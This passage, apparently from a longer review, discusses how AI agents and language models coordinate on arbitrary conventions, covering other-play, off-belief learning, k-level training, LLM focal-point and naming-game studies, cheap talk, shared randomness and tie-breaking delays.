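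The designers use different labels, so the program rewrites each record in a common form. It replaces the first item to appear with 0, the next new item with 1, and so on. If both players pull the same lever in the first round, that lever becomes 0 whatever the designers call it. The second round is then recorded as 0, 0 if both players repeat and 1, 1 if both switch. The program also averages over the order of the players, so it does not matter which player a designer lists first.

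Training more policies made it more likely that each designer had at least one of the preferred type. The average scores between agents from different designers were:

| Policies trained by each designer | Average score with strangers |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.50 |

With one policy, there is no choice to make. With two, both are of the wrong type about a quarter of the time. With eight, all are of the wrong type about once in 256 cases, and the score reaches its theoretical maximum.

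Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem. If every designer uses it, no designer can gain by being the only one to switch to another method. Without shared labels, no method can exceed the maximum value of the other-play objective, and designers reach that maximum when they all choose the same one of the tied policies.

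### Why an optimal solution counts as a failure

Treutlein and colleagues do not consider this theorem a success for coordinating with strangers. The seed that determines the network is itself an arbitrary convention, and the project aimed to avoid such conventions. Four of the 20 seeds they tried produced a preference for repeating, and the other 16 produced a preference for switching. Two designers who picked different seeds from these 20 would prefer the same policy only about 66% of the time.

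A shared seed could still be useful, because a central authority might recommend one to all designers, who could then use it in many games without training their agents together or sharing labels. Like Goranko and colleagues' rule of choosing the smallest string of zeros and ones, a shared seed works only for those who have agreed on it.

A preference for simplicity would break the tie less arbitrarily. It would favour repeating, which Treutlein and colleagues find the more reasonable policy. With ten levers instead of two, repeating is the only optimal policy after a match, as it was with three options in Haller and Crawford's game.

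The ten-lever version also shows that a stricter treatment of symmetry can rule out too much. Under Harsanyi and Selten's approach, the levers may be relabelled each round, so the players cannot return to the lever they matched on. They choose at random in both rounds, with an expected payoff of −0.8 each time, or −1.6 in total. Under other-play, they repeat their choice after a match, and after a miss they choose at random between the two levers they have tried. Their expected total is then −0.8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.7. Treutlein and colleagues would like an intermediate notion of symmetry that lets players use history but leaves no ties, and do not know whether one exists.

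Another example, the asymmetric lever game, suggests that the problem goes beyond the choice of tie-breaking rule. The game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the players get 1 for matching on either of the first two levers and −1 for anything else. In the third round, they get 1 if Ann pulls the third lever, whatever Ben does. The third round requires no coordination, but it lets both players tell their positions apart.

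If they pull different levers in the first round, they can now guarantee a match in the next by having one player switch while the other stays. Either player can be the one who switches. After a match, they can again both repeat or both switch. These two choices give four optimal policies under other-play, each worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Players whose policies differ in one of these choices expect only 1, and those whose policies differ in both expect 0.

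All four policies appeared in training. In the most common one, which made up 44% of the runs, Ben switches after a miss and both players repeat after a match. A designer could break the tie by choosing the policy that training finds most often, but that might be a different policy with another designer's code. Using 32 policies for each designer and a shared random network raised the average score with strangers from 0.90 to 1.97.

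Treutlein and colleagues think none of the four policies is sensible for strangers, because nothing about the extra task indicates who should switch. It would be more natural for both players to toss a coin after a miss, as they do when their positions are identical. If they also repeat after a match, they expect 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. But this policy is not optimal under other-play, so a tie-breaking rule cannot choose it, and no optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem would recommend it.

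Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a different problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning method but not labels, seeds, parameters or code. Each designer would write their own program and train an agent on a randomly chosen game. "Repeat what worked" might count as a high-level idea, while the seed of a random network would not. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they do not define the problem formally.

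### Off-belief learning

Other-play also requires someone to tell the program which symmetries the game has, and it does not prevent conventions that respect those symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) offered a method without these limitations.

An off-belief learning agent interprets earlier moves as if players had chosen them using a fixed starting policy, π₀, and plans its own move assuming that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from then on. If π₀ chooses at random, the agent infers nothing about players' intentions from their earlier moves. When its partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns the card's color but doesn't infer that the partner wants it to play the card. The agent can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts.

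The new policy chooses action a with probability

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T).

Here τ is everything the player has seen and done so far. Q(a | τ) is the player's expected reward from action a, given the assumptions about past and future play. The sum runs over all available actions a′. The temperature T is positive, and the lower it is, the more often the player picks the action with the highest expected reward.

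For a given π₀ and T, this formula has only one solution. At the last move, the player's beliefs depend only on π₀, so the value of each action is fixed. The formula then gives each action a single probability, which is the same for equally good actions. Those probabilities fix the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Separate runs therefore cannot settle on different conventions, except through errors in training.

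Hu and colleagues tested this with a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points. Self-play agents used the light as a signal, but separate runs gave it opposite meanings, so agents paired across runs earned 10 points about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. Off-belief learning agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

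The method also worked well in Hanabi. Agents that drew no conclusions from their partners' choices scored 20.92 with their own partners and 20.85 with agents from other runs. They knew both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards they played.

Repeating the process with π₁ as the starting policy produces a second-level agent. This agent expects its partner to have shared useful facts, so it can infer something from the partner's choice of hint. After four levels, the agents scored 24.10 with their own partners and 23.76 with strangers. In the small game with Alice and Bob, however, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels as training errors grew.

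### Where off-belief learning still meets a tie

The proof that off-belief learning can produce only one policy applies to games in which players move one at a time. Hu and colleagues point out that a coordination game with one simultaneous move has no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either solution.

One proposal is to put simultaneous moves in an artificial order, without letting the second player see the first player's choice. Suppose Ann "moves" first in the train game and π₀ is random. Ben assumes Ann followed π₀ and chose by tossing a coin, so both stations are worth ½ to him and he tosses a coin too. Ann foresees this and has no reason to prefer either station. The policy is now unique, but Ann and Ben still meet only half the time.

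If π₀ instead gave St Pancras a probability of 51%, Ben would go there at a low enough temperature. Ann would foresee that and join him. They would always meet, but only because their designers had agreed on a starting policy that favoured St Pancras.

In the lever game, off-belief learning can do worse than other-play. Against a partner who pulls each of the ten levers at random, a lever that pays 1 has an expected payoff of 0.1, and the odd lever has one of 0.09. At a low temperature, Ben therefore chooses at random among the nine levers that pay 1, and Ann's best reply is to do the same. Their expected payoff is 0.11, compared with 0.9 under other-play. A second level does not help, because Ben then assumes that Ann pulled one of the nine, which lowers the odd lever's expected payoff further.

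### A second attempt at k-level training

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, retried the level-k training that had performed poorly in 2020 and got much better results, mainly by changing when each level trained.

They first trained five levels one after another, for 24 hours each, starting with a partner that moved at random. The fifth-level agents averaged 22.77 with the fourth-level agents they had trained with, but only 17.04 with fourth-level agents from other runs. They also lost all their lives in about 20% of games with unfamiliar agents, compared with 0.4% with familiar ones. Each level had adapted too closely to a partner with a fixed policy.

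Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at the same time, regularly updating each agent's copy of the level below. Agents practised with partners that started out almost random and kept changing, so they saw more varied situations and could rely less on private signals. The fifth-level agents scored 23.16 with unfamiliar fourth-level agents and lost all their lives in only 0.6% of those games.

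In a further version, they trained an additional agent to play well with all the levels, giving the most weight to the top two. The average scores of the different methods were:

| Method | With separately trained agents | With an agent imitating people |
|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| **k-level, one level at a time** | 17.17 | 13.03 |
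| **k-level, all levels together** | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| **k-level with the additional agent** | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Even the version that trained one level at a time did far better than Hu and colleagues' earlier attempt, whose best average score with unfamiliar partners was 6.87. So some of the improvement must come from other changes to the training, and the earlier failure was weaker evidence against the idea than it seemed.

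Other-play agents did well with partners from separate other-play training runs but poorly with the agent that imitated people. They almost always hinted the number of a card they wanted their partner to play. Every run produced this preference, so it did no harm in cross-play. But when Hu and colleagues paired these agents with one that preferred colour hints, the pairs averaged only 4.05, while fourth-level off-belief learning agents scored 21.78 with the same partner.

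K-level training still does not solve pure ties. In the lever game, if a first-level agent happens to choose one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, every higher level in that run will copy it, but agents in another run may settle on a different lever. The method works in Hanabi because hints contain facts that agents can build on.

### What the designers still have to share

Each method reduces what designers must agree on, but none removes the need for agreement. In other-play, designers must recognise the same symmetries and, where several policies tie, use the same tie-breaking rule. In off-belief learning, they must share a starting policy, a temperature, a number of levels and, for simultaneous moves, an order of players. In k-level training, they must share a starting policy, a number of levels and, as Cui and colleagues found, a training schedule.

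Some of these choices are easier to reach independently than others. Two designers who want a starting policy that favours nothing will both think of random play, but they have no reason to choose the same seed. They can arrive at random play independently because it treats all interchangeable options alike, but for the same reason it cannot help Ann and Ben choose a station. To break that tie, both designers need to include the same ingredient, one that treats the stations differently.

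Later research has tried to reduce these requirements further. Other-play needed a list of symmetries, which are hard to find in a large game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a method for discovering symmetries that requires neither a list of them nor a description of how the game works. It reports that separately trained agents coordinate better with this method than with relabelling based on the game's own symmetries.

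Others have questioned the test. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes cross-play between agents trained by the same method from cross-play between agents trained by different methods, and notes that other-play and off-belief learning are designed for the first case. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses how well such methods withstand differences in implementation, a question Treutlein and colleagues left open.

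Other-play is also used outside fully cooperative games. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) simulates many agents that guess between two answers, and some of the agents are rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours. With ordinary training, these agents could earn the reward by learning a convention of starting from the same guess before receiving any signal from each other, which would make the simulation unrealistic. The researchers prevent this with other-play, relabelling the two answers separately for each agent so that no agent has a reason to favour one without evidence.

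*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that when several things the agents might refer to are still symmetric, removing arbitrary conventions does not determine which one they should coordinate on. Its agents therefore also use shared attention, a signal from their situation that can single out one option even when the structure of the game cannot.

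## Focal points in language models

Other-play stops agents from relying on labels. Language models learn from human writing, in which people name, rank and compare things, so they may learn which options stand out to people. If so, a model could share focal points with a person, or with another model it has never interacted with, without being designed to.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people, 14 of them in Amsterdam and the other 14 in Nottingham. The models received the same three instructions as the people: pick, guess or coordinate. The prompts for guessing and coordinating told the model that the other participant was also a language model. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the answers.

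They divided the coordination index by its chance level, so 1 again means no better than random. With five options, the highest possible score is 5. The average scores of people and of two families of models were:

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam: pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam: guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam: coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
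| **Nottingham: pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham: guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham: coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models matched far more often than people when picking without trying to coordinate. People follow their own tastes and so choose different things, whereas repeated runs of one model share leanings. When people tried to coordinate, their average rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family's average rose by more than 0.29. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from similar inclinations rather than a search for an option that a partner would also find.

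The main comparison pools seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the last being two OpenAI models that anyone can download. This mixed group also beat people at picking and was competitive with people in Amsterdam, but it clearly lost to people in Nottingham when guessing or coordinating. Models from the same family matched each other better because their answers varied less. The paper says people in Nottingham outperform single families too, but in its own averages the Llama models did better than people there and the Qwen models did about as well. The claim may hold for GPT-oss, which those averages leave out.

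### Where people and models chose differently

The options in one Nottingham question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers.

Another question offered a choice of prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate mostly chose money and scored 4.33, which means that two of them would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they were choosing without trying to coordinate.

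Aharon and colleagues also tried a prompt that recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. The models' score for coordinating on the prizes rose to 3.25, but their most common answer became "win nothing". That choice is reasonable because it is the only option without a prize, but it would not help a model match someone who chose money.

People and models also favored different answers when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida when coordinating and scored 2.88. The models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. When the prompt recommended something different, they chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The two groups did about equally well among themselves, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to coordinate.

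When choosing among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. People who were guessing mostly picked 2000. Both years are unique in some way, but few people would notice that 1979 is prime.

### Matching people instead of other models

Two groups can each have a high coordination index but favor different options. To see how well people and models would match each other, Aharon and colleagues compared the index for people alone with the index for people pooled with GPT-oss-120B. Under the plain instruction to coordinate, adding the model lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

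The drop in Nottingham was large. Starting from the people's average of 2.18, it leaves a score of about 1.31. If half of the answers in the pool came from people and half from the model, then about a quarter of the possible pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two runs of the model, and half of one of each. Let M be the score for two runs of the model and X the score for a person and the model. Then

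1.31 ≈ ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × M + ½ × X.

M cannot be much below 1, because answers match least often when they are spread evenly over the options. X is therefore at most about 1.03. On this estimate, people and the model matched no more often than they would by chance.

The researchers tried to close such gaps with a cultural prompt. In the coordination task, they told the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. The scores of the mixed group of models rose to match or exceed those of people. On the question about times of the week, nearly all the models now chose Saturday night and scored 4.74.

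The prompt did less to help models match people. Adding GPT-oss-120B to the human answers still lowered the Nottingham coordination score by 0.49, though it made little difference in Amsterdam. The prompt also both mentioned a city and replaced the model partner with a human one, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

### More reasoning and the first option on the list

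GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which change how much it writes before answering. Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain from higher settings on the city questions, and sometimes the scores fell. People, by contrast, can often find a better clue by thinking longer.

A possible reason appears in the written reasoning, where GPT-oss-120B often produced a long rationale and then fell back on an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two players who both followed this rule could still choose differently, just as Ann and Ben could if each took the station at the top of their own timetable.

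With the culture prompt and the high setting, GPT-oss-120B also relied on clues that were too obscure. It often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, and red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Someone from Nottingham might recognise either reason, but would still need to expect their partner to think of it too.

The preference for first options may also have inflated the models' scores, because the researchers used only three orders for each question. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and the index compares all 90 of its answers. Two answers given in the same order are certain to match, and about a third of the pairs are of this kind. The remaining pairs match about one time in five. The expected score is

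5 × (0.326 × 1 + 0.674 × 0.2) ≈ 2.3.

This score is higher than people's average coordination score in either city, although the model used no information that a partner with a freshly shuffled list would share. The table of scores therefore cannot show that models find focal points better than people do. Reshuffling the list for every run would have reduced this rule's score to its true value of 1.

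In a different game, the Bargaining Table, model size helped more consistently than reasoning. Two players see a board with several discs of different values, and each privately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, its new owner gains its value; otherwise, both lose a fifth of that value. The players' interests partly conflict, but the positions on the board suggest a compromise in which each disc goes to the nearest player.

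Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with recorded human choices in this game. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows the nearest-player rule. With the plain prompt, people paired with it averaged about 32 points, compared with 19 for people paired with the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Both models averaged about 28.5 points. The larger model's human partners scored higher because it avoided more disputes. Higher reasoning settings again did not reliably improve results.

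These findings about reasoning are based on two models from 2025. An appendix charts the city scores of GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the researchers left them out of the main analysis because their full reasoning is not visible.

### What the labels contribute

Shuffling the list removes any advantage of position, but the options still have shared labels, since "Saturday night" refers to the same option for every participant. Without such labels, agents choosing among interchangeable options could match only by chance.

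The models' successes therefore show that models can use associations they share with other models, and sometimes with people, but not that capable agents escape the problem of equally good conventions. Better models could still succeed where these failed, because people found a clue in many of these questions, and a model that knew more about people could find it too. It would succeed because it had better information about its partner, and Gilbert already accepted such information as a reason to choose a focal point.

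Experimenters can test how much a model relies on option labels by changing which outcome each label stands for. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does this with the battle of the sexes game. Coordinating on option A favours the first player in one version and the second player in the other. A model that prefers A in both versions is probably responding to the letter rather than the payoffs.

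### Conventions in populations of models

Models can also build conventions from their own history of play. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game. In most runs, 24 copies of one model played in randomly chosen pairs. Both copies in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each copy could see the results of its last five games, but its prompt described a single partner and no wider population.

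Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reached general agreement on a letter by about the fifteenth round of play across the population. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of up to 200 copies also reached agreement, as did populations that could use all 26 letters. In the 26-letter game, copies of Llama 3 strongly favoured A from the start and settled on it.

The researchers then left only two letters, Q and M. Individual copies of each model showed no significant preference between them in their first game, yet most populations ended up using M:

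| | Populations settling on M | Populations settling on Q | Chance that two populations agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| **Llama 3.1** | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| **Llama 2** | 36 | 4 | 82% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 26 | 14 | 53% |

The last column applies the coordination index to whole populations. Two Claude populations drawn from these runs would agree only slightly more often than two fair coin tosses would match, although every copy was the same model with the same instructions. If each population's choice were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would happen about 8% of the time.

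The Llama 3.1 populations show how a bias can appear after an even start. Copies nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and nearly always switched after a miss, but their third choices depended on which letters they had used. Copies that missed with M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases. Copies that missed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. A structural rule would give these two choices the same probability, because they differ only in the letters' names.

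Even meaningless labels produced such biases. Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with pairs of random six-character strings, chosen so that a copy of Llama 3 had almost no preference between the two at first. The populations still tended to settle on one string more often than the other. All copies saw the same strings, and the model's response to them could build up over repeated games.

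A bias can also make one convention easier to overturn than another. In a group of 48 copies of Llama 3 that all used Q, one copy that always played M could convert the rest, but overturning M took six copies that always played Q. Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M without any copy that always played M. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five copies out of 24 could overturn either letter by always playing the other.

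### Whether the models already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have been repeating what they had read about coordination games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether these resembled anything in social science. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg also noted that the program cuts an agent's list of words down to the last one that matched, which makes agreement easier.

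The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this update rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that recognising the game does not tell a model which letter to choose. When they asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player. If each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed.

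Both sides may be right about different parts of the process. The models could have learned from human writing to repeat what works, which would break Goyal and Janssen's tie between repeating and alternating but not the tie between Q and M. On this view, what Barrie and Törnberg call data leakage helps models coordinate by giving them a shared rule before they interact.

### Different models, different conventions

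Separate populations of one model often agree because the copies have the same biases, but populations of different models may not. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then used these probabilities to simulate many populations. When the options were "her" and "his", individual copies of all four models started with nearly the same leanings, but populations of Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

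Larger populations made the outcome more predictable. When populations of GPT-4o copies chose between "White" and "African", the share that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the populations grew. For nearly every model and pair of words, populations above a certain size always reached the same result. That size ranged from two copies of the model to about 10,000.

In the evolutionary models of driving, identical towns choose different sides by chance. By contrast, separate large populations of the same language model nearly always choose the same convention. The disagreements between language models are systematic and would persist if the simulations were run again. Flint and colleagues simulated only groups in which every agent used the same model, so their results do not show what would happen if agents using different models met. Such agents would probably fail to coordinate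 at first, and might then adjust if they could keep playing.

Newer models gave a partly different result in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which measured how agents choose between two opinions when they know how the rest of their group is divided. The agents ran on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed stable or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. Agents were not rewarded for matching, so this is not a direct test of the naming game. If the same pattern held there, two large groups of agents running the same model could settle on different conventions simply because they started with different majorities.

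## Communication, shared randomness and the claim that capable agents will cope

Most of the failures described so far involve agents that cannot talk, have no history together and get one attempt. An optimist could reply that capable agents will seldom be in that position. The argument has three premises:

1. Capable agents will notice when several conventions are equally good.
2. They will know some way of breaking the tie, such as talking, tossing a coin or letting one of them go first.
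3. They will be able to use it when they need it, at little cost.

If all three hold, the problem should fade as agents become more capable. People break ties in these ways every day, but each way relies on something the agents already share, so whether it helps depends on what they share.

### Talking first

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to send and does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Suppose Ann can send Ben a one-word telegram before she sets out. If she writes "Marylebone" and he expects her to go where she says, he goes there and they meet. She has no reason to lie, because misleading him would hurt her as much as him.

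*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which a firm has to give Sally one of two jobs, and only she knows whether her ability is high or low. Both sides do best if she gets the demanding job when her ability is high and the undemanding one when it is low. In one equilibrium she tells the truth and the firm believes her, but this outcome does not follow from the payoffs alone. In another equilibrium she says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, and the firm understands the code. She could even say the opposite of the truth, provided the firm interpreted it that way.

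In another equilibrium, the firm ignores whatever Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job. She then has no reason to prefer one message to another, and if her messages carry no information, the firm is right to ignore them. In the example, Sally's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the firm's from 2 to 1.5. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and one exists whenever players add cheap talk to a game.

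Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. This argument from introspection is convincing, but the usual meaning of a word is itself a convention. Goyal and Janssen mention that philosophers, including Lewis and Hodgson, have treated language and truth-telling as a coordination problem.

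If players send a message in a code they do not share, they match no more often than by chance. The same is true if each player numbers the options privately.

Two language models trained on human writing are in a much better position, because either can write "Marylebone" and expect the other to understand. They can solve the train game immediately by talking, as long as only one of them makes a proposal.

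### When both speak at once

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben send telegrams at the same moment, each naming a station at random. Half the time they name the same one. Otherwise their proposals conflict. If both stick to their own proposal or both give way, they miss each other. They meet only if exactly one gives way, so they face the same coordination problem as in the telephone game.

Cooper and Kühn argue that in experiments where players choose from a limited set of messages, players cannot reach an agreement in a single simultaneous round, so even the "right" message may have little effect. They expected messages sent in turn to work better.

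In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling analysed one-way and two-way messages with a level-k model. Their level-0 players choose at random, announce their choice truthfully and ignore what they hear. Players at every level tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. In the model, both kinds of message lead to the best equilibrium in two-player games of common interest if each player is at level 2 or higher.

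Their main analysis excludes games in which a player gets exactly the same payoff from two different outcomes, but such ties make a large difference. In the train game, a level-1 player goes wherever the other's message says, because she assumes the other won't change plans. A level-2 player expects the other to follow her message, so she goes where she said she would. A level-1 player and a level-2 player therefore always meet. Two players at the same level miss each other if they name different stations, because level-1 players both switch and level-2 players both keep to their plans. They meet only half the time, as if they had never exchanged messages.

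More rounds of talk help if the players share a rule for using them. They could keep naming stations at random until they name the same one, then go there. If they have time for r rounds and guess when the talk fails, they meet with probability

1 − (1/2)^(r + 1).

Three rounds are enough for 94%, and ten for more than 99.9%.

Even a slight conflict of interest changes this. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied talk in games like the battle of the sexes and found that it helps, but cannot bring about complete coordination if there is any conflict at all. In his model, as Ellingsen and Östling describe it, players act on any pair of messages that fits one of the equilibria without randomising. Otherwise they fall back on the equilibrium they would have played without talk. Applying this to the restaurants Luigi's and Fabio's, where a player's favourite is worth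 2 and the other restaurant 1, gives the second column of results below:

| Rounds of talk | Chance of meeting in the train game | Chance of meeting in the battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 44% |
| **1** | 75% | 62% |
| **2** | 88% | 66% |
| **Any number** | Approaches 100% | Never above 67% |

With one round of talk, each player demands their favourite restaurant with probability 0.8. With two rounds, each demands it in the first round with probability 0.94, because there will be another chance to agree. Players in a pure tie have no favourite to insist on, so the only drawback of extra rounds is the time they take.

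### Learning what the other agent means

Agents without a common language could try to learn each other's. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to Communicate in a Decentralized Environment*, worked out a method for agents that share a goal but built up their languages separately. Each agent considers several possible translations. A translation τ gives every pair of messages, one from each language, a probability τ(σ, σ′) of meaning the same thing. If the agent assigns probability P(τ) to each translation, its overall confidence that σ and σ′ mean the same is

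Σ P(τ) × τ(σ, σ′).

The agent acts on the most probable meaning, observes what happens and revises its probabilities.

Suppose Ann always sends the word "zib" when she is going to one particular station out of ten, and Ben doesn't know which. Each time he receives it, he tries a station and crosses it off if she isn't there. If he learns only whether they met, he needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one.

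Goldman and colleagues state that their method requires agents to share enough context to limit the possible meanings to a small set, since otherwise they could not begin to interpret each other. The agents' observations must also tell them something about whether they acted correctly. The method takes each agent's rules for acting and speaking as given, so only the interpretation of messages has to change.

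That last condition matters a great deal when the conventions are equally good, because Ben can learn Ann's language only if she keeps using it. Suppose there are two stations, and Ann and Ben miss each other. If Ann then reverses the meaning of her words while Ben reverses his reading of them, they will miss each other again, even though each made a sensible correction.

Even then, learning can be demanding. In one example, an agent understands every word of its partner's reports except "left" and "right". The partner reports that it has turned left or right, then reports a long series of moves upwards. When the agent eventually learns the two words, it can find its partner only if it still remembers the first report. Goldman and colleagues also count the problem as solved once the agents do as well from then on as they would have done with a common language, however much their earlier mistakes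 hurt their performance.

Goldman and colleagues illustrate miscommunication with NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. The teams that designed it exchanged calculations without realising that some were in metric units and others in imperial. The spacecraft followed a faulty flight path and crashed. They suggest that it might have survived if it had been able to notice that it was too close to the surface and reinterpret its instructions, though it would have had only one approach in which to do so.

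The orbiter also counts against the first premise of the optimistic argument. The engineers were highly capable, and a short message would have settled which units to use, but nobody asked because they didn't know there was anything to settle.

### A coin that both players can see

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on a random signal. The signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody can gain by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. More precisely, let μ(a, b) be the probability that the signal recommends a to Ann and b to Ben, and let u be Ann's payoff. For every action a that it might recommend to her and every alternative a′, it must be true that

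Σ μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Ben's actions b. The same must hold for Ben with his own payoffs.

In the train game, a coin toss that both can see is enough for Ann and Ben to coordinate. They go to St Pancras on heads and Marylebone on tails. If the coin shows heads, Ann gets 1 by going to St Pancras and nothing by going to Marylebone, so she follows the signal. Ben does the same, so they always meet.

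But Ann and Ben still need a rule for turning the coin's result into a station, and "heads means Marylebone" works as well as "heads means St Pancras". If Ann uses one rule and Ben the other, they miss each other on every toss. If each picks a rule at random, they meet half the time, as they would without a coin.

Ann and Ben could just as well have agreed to go to St Pancras every time, so the coin gains them nothing in a pure tie. It is far more useful in the battle of the sexes. Once the players have agreed on what heads means, tossing the coin to choose between Luigi's and Fabio's settles the conflict fairly and gives each of them 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 when they randomise separately.

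A public random number can also help when the options are new each time. Players might agree to sort the options alphabetically by name and use the number to pick one. This works for any list, but both players must know the options' names and agree on how to sort them. The shared random network that Treutlein and colleagues used to break ties between policies has the same limitation, since designers must first agree on a seed.

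### Letting one agent go first

If Ben can see Ann board the train for Marylebone, they don't need language to coordinate. He only has to recognise what she has done and follow her. The difficulty is deciding who moves first. If both wait to see what the other does, neither goes anywhere, and if both set off at once, neither has a move to follow.

Random delays are a good way round this. Suppose two vehicles meet in a narrow corridor and each waits for a random time of up to T seconds. The one that sets off first drives through and the other pulls aside. If a vehicle needs d seconds to notice that the other has moved, both set off with probability

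1 − (1 − d/T)².

With d at half a second, the results are:

| Longest possible delay | Chance that both set off | Average wait before the first moves |
|---|---|---|
| **1 second** | 75% | 0.3 seconds |
| **10 seconds** | 10% | 3 seconds |
| **100 seconds** | 1% | 33 seconds |

Reliability therefore takes time. Two robots carrying boxes can spare ten seconds, but two vehicles closing on each other at speed can't. Both agents must also know that the one with the shorter delay has priority, and their delays must be independent. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed would wait for the same length of time.

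### Following an authority

A standard lets agents coordinate without talking, tossing coins or waiting, as when drivers who know the law all keep to the same side. An authority can choose the standard arbitrarily and still help everyone, because the options are equally good.

Agents benefit only if they recognise the same authority, know that its rule covers their situation and interpret the rule in the same way. Metric and imperial units are both well-established standards, but they didn't help the orbiter because its designers didn't all use the same one. Somebody must also have foreseen the situation. An authority can decide which side of the road to drive on long before two particular cars meet, but it is harder to write a rule for every object that two household robots from different makers might both try to pick up.

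Choosing a standard may also involve a conflict of interest. Two firms may both prefer any common standard to none, while each hopes its own design will win. Farrell mentions compatibility standards as a case where his analysis applies.

### Exact copies

Identical agents could perhaps avoid the problem. Let a program's choice be f(x, s), where x is everything it receives as input and s is the sequence of random numbers it uses. If two copies have the same x and the same s, they must give the same answer, however many options are tied. They do not need to predict each other or know that the other exists.

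Whether the same answer is a success depends on the game. In the train game it is, but in the telephone game both copies ring back or both wait. The copies' inputs may also label the options differently, as two timetables that list the stations in different orders would. With two options, the possible results are:

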